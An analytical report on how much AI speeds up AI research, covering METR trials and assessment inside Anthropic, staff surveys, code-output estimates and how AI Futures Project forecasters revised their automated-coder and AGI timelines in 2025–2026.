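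Uplift in value generally falls between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time well. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped them, so their uplift in value may fall outside this range. In the second trial, developers withheld the tasks best suited to AI. The remaining tasks were probably closer to their old work, so the uplift measured on them would understate the gain in value. But counting the full saving on a 20-hour task would overstate the gain if the developer would never have done that task by hand.

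The trials are an even less direct measure of software R&D uplift, because research also needs good ideas and compute. If coding is half of a researcher's work and the rough weights from Kwa's calculation apply, the first trial's 0.84x becomes a software R&D uplift of 0.95x, and the reproduction trial's 2.11x becomes 1.23x. The drop from 2.11x to 1.23x is mostly based on assumptions, because the trials measured neither the share of coding nor the weights.

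In an observational study of ordinary software, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains at the level of tasks led to much smaller gains in released software, which they attribute to the human work that remains. The result may not carry over to research, which has different bottlenecks from app development. To measure software R&D uplift directly, a company would have to give whole research teams different access to AI, hold their compute fixed, and compare how much each team improved the company's algorithms.

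## Why did lower speedup estimates push forecasts later in 2025?

During 2025, Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2035, and Kokotajlo moved his from 2028 to about 2030. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The largest change in their model was that AI helped researchers less in the years before a superhuman coder (SC). But Lifland's estimate of how much AI was already helping was 1.1x in both April and December.

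### The revisions in order

A history published by the AI Futures Project gives these medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | – |
| August 2025 | – | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | December 2030 |

Lifland attributed his July revision to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". "Downlift" was METR's finding that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. This evidence was new, since METR (2026) dates the trial's data to February to June 2025. Lifland did not say which corrections he meant or how much each reason contributed. The May revision, which moved his two models' medians 15 to 18 months later, probably accounted for a large part of the July revision.

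The trial could have affected Lifland's forecast directly by lowering his estimate of today's speedup, but that effect should have been small. In the earlier example with 60 months of progress left, SC is 39 months away if today's speedup is 1.1x, and 46 months away if it is 1.01x, where AI tools give almost no help. That seven-month difference is much less than the two years by which he moved his median. The trial may have mattered more as a reason to distrust optimistic estimates in general, though he did not say so.

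He attributed the November revision to early results from the AI Futures Model, which came out the following month. So the second half of his four-year change came from a new model rather than a new experiment.

Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February, mainly because he found the argument behind the benchmarks and gaps model convincing. In August he moved it to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose reasoning he broadly agreed with. In November he said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario.

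He gave his fullest explanation in December. He felt that the automated coder (AC) could not be more than five years away, because coding agents had improved so much in the past year. The new model's results conflicted with this intuition, and he thought the intuition was probably wrong. With his settings, the model predicted AC in 2029, and he added a year, partly out of caution.

He also leaned towards attributing a recent acceleration in METR's time horizons to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Companies could not keep expanding it at that pace once it took up most of their training compute, so he expected the time-horizon trend to slow down. But he also had private information that suggested earlier dates, and he expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier within a few months.

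### Five years between two models

When the AI Futures Project released its new model, it also published a comparison with the time horizon extension model from AI 2027. It ran each model once with Lifland's median parameters. The old model predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. Both dates are for SC, so the project's switch to automated coder (AC) as its main milestone doesn't explain any of the difference.

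The project describes the change as 3.25 to 5 years. The lower figure applies if every doubling of the time horizon in the old model needs the same amount of progress, which moves the old date to September 2028. The five-year figure is the closer comparison, because the new model's median settings also make each doubling easier than the last. It breaks down roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay to SC |
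|---|---|
| AI automation helps less before SC | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to software progress | 1 year |

Slower growth in compute and staff, or in time horizons, would delay SC even if AI gave researchers no help. The year attributed to experiment compute is harder to classify, because a shortage of chips slows research by people but also limits how much a company gains from extra AI labour. The research speedup therefore explains about two of the five years, and part of a third.

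### Which version of the old model?

The AI 2027 model had two published versions by December. The forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic now shows both, with a median for the time horizon model of August 2027 in the April version and February 2029 in Lifland's May revision. The December comparison does not name the version it uses, but it must be the April one, because the comparison lists problems that the May revision had already addressed. It says the old model got diminishing returns wrong and left out experiment compute, but the May revision dealt with diminishing returns and combined labour with compute.

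The date also fits. The rough calculation for the April model used Lifland's median inputs, shrinking doubling times and the speedup as coded. It put SC 21 months after April 2025, in January 2027.

The five-year change therefore already includes the 18 months from the May correction. Adding them again would count the correction twice and give a total of six and a half years.

The apparent size of the December change depends heavily on which version of the old model is used for comparison. In the full simulations, the new model's median was also about five years later than the April version's, but only about three and a half years later than the May version's. Fixing the coding error as well would have put the old model's median at November 2029, a little under three years before the new model's. Corrections to the old model thus account for nearly half of the apparent five-year change.

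### Three ways to lower the speedup

A forecaster can reduce the contribution of AI help by lowering the estimate of today's uplift, assuming that uplift grows more slowly on the way to SC, or assuming that the same uplift produces less progress. "Lower speedup estimates" could mean any of these, but they had very different effects in 2025.

The speedup AI was already giving researchers had little effect on the forecasts. A reader of the December announcement pointed out that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The reader argued that AI help could not have caused this, because it happened at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much with coding. Lifland replied that the model already reflected this, because his median settings put AI's current speedup of software R&D at 1.1x.

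The 1.1x estimate was the same as in April, but under the April model it should have risen. On a 60-month path, Lifland's formula gives about 1.2x by the end of 2025 as he intended it, and about 1.6x as he coded it. The AI 2027 website had shown a little under 1.33x for December. Keeping the estimate at 1.1x was therefore a small downgrade from what the forecasters had expected by then, and would push forecasts later by a few months at most.

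The path towards SC changed more. The coding error explains half of the difference between the path in the April code and the path in the new model. The other half exists because the path Lifland had intended was also more optimistic than the new one.

The new model calculates uplift from the share of coding tasks AI can do, instead of drawing a line between two guesses about uplift. The forecasters set the curve for that share to match their estimate of today's coding uplift and to reach 100% at the effective compute required for AC. Between those points, the tasks people still do limit the total uplift until late in the process.

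With Kokotajlo's settings, coding becomes about ten times as fast only in May 2030, after the model's 2029 date for an automated coder (AC). The takeoff forecast published with AI 2027 had assumed a speedup of about 100x at superhuman coder (SC), although SC is a more demanding milestone than AC.

Adding diminishing returns, which the April model had left out, reduced the effect of any given uplift. The 60-month example shows the size of this reduction. The last row assumes that cumulative research would double every year without extra AI help.

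| Treatment of AI help | Months to SC |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 60 |
| Speedup as coded in April | 31 |
| Intended speedup | 39 |
| Intended speedup with diminishing returns | 49 |

AI help saves 29 months in the April version and 11 months after both corrections, although all three versions with AI help assume the same speedups of 1.1x for today and 8.5x for SC.

The project did not say how much of the two years in its breakdown came from diminishing returns and how much from the lower path, but a rough split is possible for the case it compared, in which the doublings get easier. In that case, correcting the coding error moves SC from 21 months away to 27. If those six months are half of the delay from the lower path, the path accounts for about one year and diminishing returns for the other. Lifland's May estimate for diminishing returns was similar, at 13 months, though it also covers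 a change in how the model combined labour and compute. The two effects overlap, so the split depends somewhat on which one is corrected first.

### Better modelling or new evidence?

The AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. Its breakdown supports this, because automation before SC and experiment compute account for three of the five years, and both are changes to how the model works.

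The project traces only 0.6 years of the shift directly to a new measurement, which showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old median parameters predicted. That measurement is evidence about what AI can do rather than how much it speeds up research.

Even that evidence was ambiguous, partly because the doubling time depended on the start date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon was doubling about every seven months if counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, but about every five months if counted from April, when AI 2027 was published and the forecasters' simulations started. The second figure is close to the 4.5 months the forecasters had assumed. The comparison also left out 50% time horizons, on which the newer Claude Opus 4.5 had done well.

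The other new parameter estimates, and the slower projections for compute and staff, are based partly on data and partly on judgement. Even if all of them came from new evidence, modelling changes would still account for the larger share of the shift to later forecasts.

The breakdown does not include METR's slowdown result. The project did cite it in December, alongside a survey in which Anthropic researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity, and concluded that the true effect was unclear but probably above zero. Because the two sources conflicted, keeping the estimate at 1.1x was defensible, though neither source had determined that figure.

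So measurement did not drive the December change, and the trial most clearly influenced Lifland's July forecast. It could also have made the forecasters more willing to accept low speedups on the way to SC, since developers in the trial had been so wrong about their own gains, but there is no record of this. The two corrections to the April model would have been right whatever the trial had found.

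The modelling changes also vary in how well supported they are. The coding error was a plain mistake, and the forecasters had never meant to leave out diminishing returns. Choosing a path lower than the one Lifland originally intended has weaker support, because it depends on the assumed shape of the automation curve, which nobody had measured.

In a related objection, one commenter on the December model argued that the real-world connection between time horizons and research speedup is very unclear, so no one should use the time horizon trend to predict uplift without either a simple, robust model or an experiment to check it. A member of the project replied that the model uses time horizons only to set the effective compute required for AC. A separate automation curve then determines the uplift.

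The reply corrects a misunderstanding about the model, but an error in the required compute would still shift the whole automation curve and change the uplift at every point before AC. The project member also thought that a model of how programmers delegate work to agents and review the results would be more accurate, but the team couldn't finish one in time.

### Why the overall forecasts moved by different amounts

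Lifland's overall forecast moved less than his model did because it already included part of the model's five-year change. In April his overall median for SC was 2030, later than either of his models gave. He had added the extra time partly because he expected the models to contain mistakes he had not found. They did, and in December he said he was glad he had added it.

His overall median for automating coding went from 2030 to mid-2032. The first date was for SC and the second is for AC, which is easier to reach, so the median would have moved somewhat more if the definition had stayed the same.

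His AGI median moved further because he also expected a longer wait after coding is automated. In April he had added one year to his SC date to get his AGI date. By January 2026 his AGI median was about two and a half years after his AC median. The longer gap accounts for about a year and a half of the change in his AGI forecast, though it would have grown by less if measured from SC both times.

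The longer wait comes from the part of the model that covers progress after full automation. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of software R&D uplift after full automation took about 30% less time than the one before. In the median case of the new model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste were improving. Growth in compute still speeds up progress, but the acceleration is weaker than in the AI 2027 model. Some of the delay in Lifland's AGI date therefore comes from this weaker acceleration rather than from partial automation.

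The model's dates also moved less with Kokotajlo's settings. When a reader of the announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog described the change as 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied that for him it was more like 2027 to 2029. He and Lifland differ importantly in the time horizon they require for AC, so they could give different dates even if they agreed completely about the research speedup. Lifland's median was about 125 years, which Kokotajlo considered far more than necessary for coding to stop being the main constraint on research.

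### Did other forecasters revise for the same reason?

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, says that short timelines spread in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that forecasts then became much longer in the second half of the year. METR's trial came out in July, but other things had changed too, so the timing alone doesn't show that the trial caused the shift.

Greenblatt, whose reasoning influenced Kokotajlo, moved his median for the full automation of AI research back about two years during 2025, from early 2032 to early 2034. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explained that he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it had not happened. He thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and even if it did, it was unlikely to get from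 there to full automation in the time available. Most of the ways he still saw full automation arriving before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough.

He also thought the results of 2025 made it more reasonable to extrapolate METR's trend with a fast doubling time, which could raise the chance of full automation by 2033. But he judged that this did not outweigh the lack of unusually fast progress.

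These reasons are about how quickly AI was improving rather than how much it was helping researchers. A large research speedup should eventually show up as faster progress, but progress at the usual pace is only weak evidence against a modest speedup. If a 1.3x uplift applied to half of all progress, the overall pace would rise by only 15% at first, which forecasters could easily miss among the effects of new training methods and larger budgets.

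In December, Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, but that the data didn't exist. If there had been a good study every six months for the past few years, forecasters could estimate when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive. They would still have to predict when AI would start to improve research taste, but he trusted that step more than choosing a time horizon and guessing what it meant for research. He said that with a reliable uplift trend he would at least re-estimate the model's parameters, and possibly rebuild the model around uplift.

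## What do surveys and code counts say about the speedup in 2026?

By 2026 many developers refused to work without AI, which made controlled trials hard to run. Most of the newer evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them or from counting the code they and their AI tools produce. Self-reported uplift mostly falls between 1.4x and 4x, while Anthropic's code output per engineer had reached 8x its old level by the second quarter. Most of these figures are probably too high, and many come from Anthropic, whose staff are rating their own company's AI.

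### Anthropic's staff surveys

In a 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that staff used Claude in 60% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive. Both figures had doubled or tripled within a year. Staff would not otherwise have done about 27% of the work they did with Claude.

Anthropic's system cards for new models then reported smaller polls, each of fewer than 20 people. For Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported uplifts with a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x. For Opus 4.6, 16 employees gave answers from 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of about 2.5x.

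A much larger poll followed in March 2026, when 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams estimated how much a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, increased their output. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they were asked to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic's April system card for the model gave a geometric mean of about 4x, an average less affected by a few very large answers.

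Self-reported uplift rose from 1.5x to 4x in roughly a year, but these polls don't show a clear trend. They covered different groups and models, and Anthropic summarised some with medians and others with means. The mean fell from the Opus 4.5 poll to the Opus 4.6 poll, probably because the earlier one had picked heavy users.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them. The March poll had a much better sample, but respondents still had to imagine a month of work without AI. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4x, partly because developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

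Asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway should have excluded work they do only because AI makes it easy. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys instead think about how long their current tasks would take by hand, which gives a higher estimate of the speedup.

It also isn't clear what 4x means for the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it literally to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without its AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. A separate survey of 18 people, also in the April system card, makes that harder to believe. Only one of them thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. A true fourfold gain would be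 surprising from a model that most of them didn't think could replace an entry-level employee, though a tool can speed up every part of a job without being able to do the whole job.

### How can 4x and less than 2x both be true?

In a passage of the same system card that Kwa quotes, Anthropic called the effect on its overall progress "well short" of a sustained doubling attributable to AI. The company explained that a productivity gain on individual tasks doesn't produce an equal gain in progress, because researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through productivity alone would take about ten times the uplift it had observed.

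On that estimate, the uplift in output would have to rise from 4x to about 40x to make progress twice as fast as it would be with no uplift. If progress is proportional to a fixed power of output, that power is about 0.19, so a 4x uplift makes progress only 1.3x as fast.

Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 gives 2.1x from the same survey, and with that weight a researcher uplift of only 3.5x would double AI progress. The uplift needed for a doubling therefore differs by more than a factor of ten between the two calculations. Part of the difference may come from whether 4x means more people or faster work. Four times as many people are worth less than the same people working four times as fast, and 0.19 is within the range of 0.12 to 0.35 that Kwa uses for headcount. Anthropic has not published its method, so this explanation is a guess.

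Both of Anthropic's statements can be true if extra labour helps as little as the company thinks, or if the real uplift was below 3.5x. But the "below 2x" estimate was not neutral, because Anthropic was judging whether it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold is AI speeding up AI progress so that roughly two years' worth happens in one.

Anthropic also found that its models' benchmark scores had started rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts put the break in the trend. But the people behind the gains it could identify said in interviews that AI had not helped them much. Anthropic also checked early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller or of a different kind than staff had first thought, and sometimes the model had carried out a person's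 idea. These cases give some reason to think enthusiasm inflated the survey answers too.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median responses were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers.

METR asked people about value in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. The first and third questions should give nearly equivalent answers, since someone who would have needed two months instead of one should also have delivered about half the value in one month. The answers differed noticeably, so the wording of a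 question can change the result by a large part of the gain it is meant to measure.

Value was lower than speed, as METR had expected, because the speed figure counts the full time saved on tasks that people would have skipped without AI. In the earlier example of an engineer who writes documents and code, AI makes her 3x faster on her new mix of tasks and multiplies the value of her work by 2.24. Those numbers are close to the survey's medians, so a change in the mix of work could explain most of the difference between speed and value. Value can also be higher than the speed figure would imply, because AI may let someone do important work that they could not have done without it.

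METR also asked the same question about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The 2025 figure is probably too high. METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time, although on work where AI may have helped less than usual.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may know better than most people how far perceptions can differ from measurements, they may overcorrect for that difference, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

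There are other signs of exaggeration. Seven people answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The sample was not random either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to fill out a long questionnaire. METR paid about 70% of the participants, which should have reduced this problem but not removed it.

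As a check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of their employees' extra work.

For the people surveyed, 2x in value is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. It could still be too low for AI companies, because more than a third of the sample were academics and PhD students, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains.

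### Does eight times as much code mean twice as much research?

Counting code avoids asking people what they would have done without AI. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to rise in 2025. Kwa puts it at 2.5x the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8x in the first quarter of 2026 and 8x in the second. Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

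Kwa nevertheless argues that the eightfold increase in code implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, his Cobb-Douglas calculation, described earlier, gives an uplift of 2.83x, the square root of eight. He then checked whether this result depends on how easily code can replace other work.

He uses two equations. Let g be the coding uplift, β the share of time spent coding before AI, and σ the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If people divide their time as well as they can, researcher uplift is

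U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

and code output rises by a factor of

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The only known value is M = 8. For each value of σ, the second equation gives the required g, and the first then gives U.

| Elasticity (σ) | Implied coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
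| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The last column hardly changes because two effects cancel. If code is a poor replacement for other work, people spend less time coding as it gets faster, so output can reach 8x only if AI makes coding enormously faster. If code is a good replacement, people spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller coding uplift is enough. The cancellation is partly luck, because for values of σ near one it is exact when output has risen by e², or 7.39x, which is close to 8x.

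The share of time spent coding affects the uplift much more. In the Cobb-Douglas version, uplift is 8^β, where β is the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Uplift falls below 2x if that share was less than a third, and is 1.87x at 30%. Kwa fixed the share at half because that was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it.

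AI probably also speeds up some kinds of code more than others. Kwa divided code into low-stakes work, such as a quick script, and high-stakes work, such as the code for a large experiment. He assumed that AI helps much less with high-stakes work, so that an 8x uplift on low-stakes work would go with a 2x uplift on high-stakes work. Many of the extra lines are then low-stakes. If half of coding time went to low-stakes work before AI, the 8x rise in code implies uplifts of 22.6x on low-stakes work and 2.8x on high-stakes work, and a researcher uplift of 2.49x. For low-stakes shares between 30% and 90%, researcher uplift is between 2.33x and 2.66x.

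These calculations treat a line of code written in 2026 as equivalent to one written in 2023, which may be wrong. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, useful output has risen only 4.4x. The version with low-stakes code then gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

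Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5x the old level, so the later rise to 8x can't come mainly from replacing human code with wordier AI code. That seems right, but people who direct many agents have less time to read the code, which Kwa acknowledges could let it bloat further.

Code that is barely worth having is a harder problem. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and rerunning all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. The equations account for some of this, because each extra line is worth less when code is plentiful, but they don't account for code people write because it has become fun. Such waste would also weaken the argument that code can replace other work, since code output could reach 8x even if the extra code were useless.

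Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, gives these objections more weight. Rush estimates that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very low value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. By the square-root rule, researcher uplift would then be about 1.6x. He finds 2x plausible but thinks Kwa's estimate relies too heavily on one number.

Another of Anthropic's figures supports that caution. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. If total output was 8 times the old level, the remaining lines, up to 20%, could amount to 1.6 times everything an engineer used to write. People probably didn't type all of those lines, since few at Anthropic still write much code by hand. The company explains that Claude wrote some of them without being credited, and that automatic generators produced others. Line counts evidently include a lot of code that no person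 would have typed.

Kwa may also have underestimated the speedup, because he assumed that AI helps only with code. If it makes the other half of the job 1.3x as fast, his 2.83x becomes 3.22x. His central estimate of about 2.5x is reasonable, but assumptions that seem about as good can give 1.6x.

### The autumn figures

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September.

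The square-root rule turns 45x into a researcher uplift of 6.7x. But 45 is far from e², so the cancellation no longer applies and the estimate depends heavily on the elasticity. Kwa's equations give 3.7x if the elasticity is 0.5 and about 12x if it is 2. The jump from 8x in a single quarter also suggests that agents were producing much more code that people would not otherwise have asked for, or that the filing used a different method of counting code. The 45x figure may accurately measure how much code Anthropic produces, but it is a much worse guide to research than 8x was.

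Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure for a general audience in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

Amdahl's law converts the 26% of work that Claude led into a speedup of at least 1.35x for researchers, if that work took no human time. Supervising Claude takes time, which lowers the figure, but Claude's help with the other 74% raises it, probably by more. This conversion therefore likely understates the speedup. The 26% may overstate how much work was automated, because Anthropic's own models rated who had led the work.

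Anthropic had already tested how well its models judge the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked a model what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are clearly improving, but the 64% doesn't show that they choose better than researchers in general, because it covers only moments when the researcher went wrong.

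AI models are far ahead of people on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The starting code leaves much room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against treating 52x as the speedup for real training. The test also covers only one part of research, so it doesn't measure how much faster AI makes research as a whole.

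### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Surveys and code counts describe people's work, and estimating the pace of progress from them takes several assumptions. METR tried to measure the pace directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished data on models, compute and staffing.

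The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other companies' models gives 1.4x. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

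*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the unpublished models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. It also reports that the results for public models alone could still be interpreted as a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the present acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had played a larger role in late 2025. That fits what Anthropic found in April, when staff credited people for the gains that led to Mythos Preview.

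The 1.9x covers all progress, including progress from larger training runs, so it isn't a software R&D uplift. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain, it adds 0.72 times the old pace. If half of the old pace came from software, software R&D is now about 2.4x as fast as before, or about 1.6x if the overall speedup is 1.4x instead of 1.9x. With Greenblatt's weight, these software speedups require researcher uplifts of roughly 5x and 2.5x. The 2.5x agrees with Kwa's central estimate, while the 5x exceeds even the uplift that Anthropic's staff claimed in March, although the models had improved by October. The comparison is rough, partly because the earlier period already included some help from AI.

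The public also can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Anthropic's own estimates had risen over the year. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated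 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from the public report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In its filing, Anthropic had stated more cautiously that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

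The 1.9x estimate is based mostly on benchmark tasks with clear answers, so it probably overstates progress in research ability. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of skills in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and the best public models reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

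The models did worse when the work depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results concern what AI can do alone, so they are weak evidence of how much it helps a researcher who supplies the judgement. But a much larger speedup would require AI to do more of the work that depends on judgement too.

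## How did measured speedup become a main input to forecasts in 2026?

In early 2026 the AI Futures forecasters still judged how far away the automated coder (AC) was mainly from time horizons. By August they gave the most weight to coding uplift. In November they brought their dates for fully automated research into 2027, based on an estimate of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress.

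### The April update

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's stated reasons mostly concerned time horizons. METR had published a new version of its measurements with a faster trend, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required for AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

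Those two changes are enough to explain Kokotajlo's revision. In December he expected to wait about 47 months. Reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens that wait by about 13 months. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each shortens the wait by about six more. The total of 19 months is close to the year and a half by which he moved his date, though this calculation ignores the model's assumption that later doublings are shorter.

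The research speedup played little part in this. The forecasters raised their estimate of current coding uplift to account for the time that had passed, and listed this among the minor changes. They also noted that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. That revenue suggested programmers found it useful, but didn't measure how much faster they were working.

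Time horizons were an awkward basis for the forecast, partly because it was uncertain what horizon AC requires. Kwa also found that changing only the assumption about how much easier each doubling gets could move the AI Futures Model's date for AC from 2028 to 2049. In August the forecasters added two other ways to estimate the distance to AC, one based on coding uplift and one on the leading AI company's revenue.

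### A cause and a gauge

Forecasts now use coding uplift in two ways. They treat it as a cause of faster progress, because AI that helps researchers shortens the time they need to reach advanced AI. They also use it to estimate how close AI already is to that point. If AI makes programmers 10x as fast, it must already be doing most of their work, so there can't be very much left for it to learn.

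Coding uplift would indicate how close AC is even if AI help had no effect on the pace of research. For example, if a company had too few chips for faster coding to speed up its progress, a coding uplift of 10x would still be a sign that AC was near.

The 2025 forecasts treated the speedup mainly as a cause of faster progress. In the earlier example, 60 months of progress remained whatever the speedup was, and raising today's value from 1.1x to 2x saved 13 months because research went faster. When coding uplift is used to estimate how close AC is, going from 1.1x to 2x moves AC about 17 months closer on Kokotajlo's assumptions, before counting any time saved by faster research.

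### A formula with three inputs

The AI Futures Project introduced the method with a simple version that uses uplift only as a gauge. It assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

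The table keeps 20x for AC and varies the other two inputs.

| Coding uplift today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months | 44 months | 71 months |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 21 |

Halving today's gain always adds one doubling time to the wait, so small uplifts need careful measurement. With Kokotajlo's doubling time, the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x changes the wait by 12 months, while the difference between 2x and 4x changes it by only 8. The doubling time matters at least as much, because any percentage error in it produces the same percentage error in the wait.

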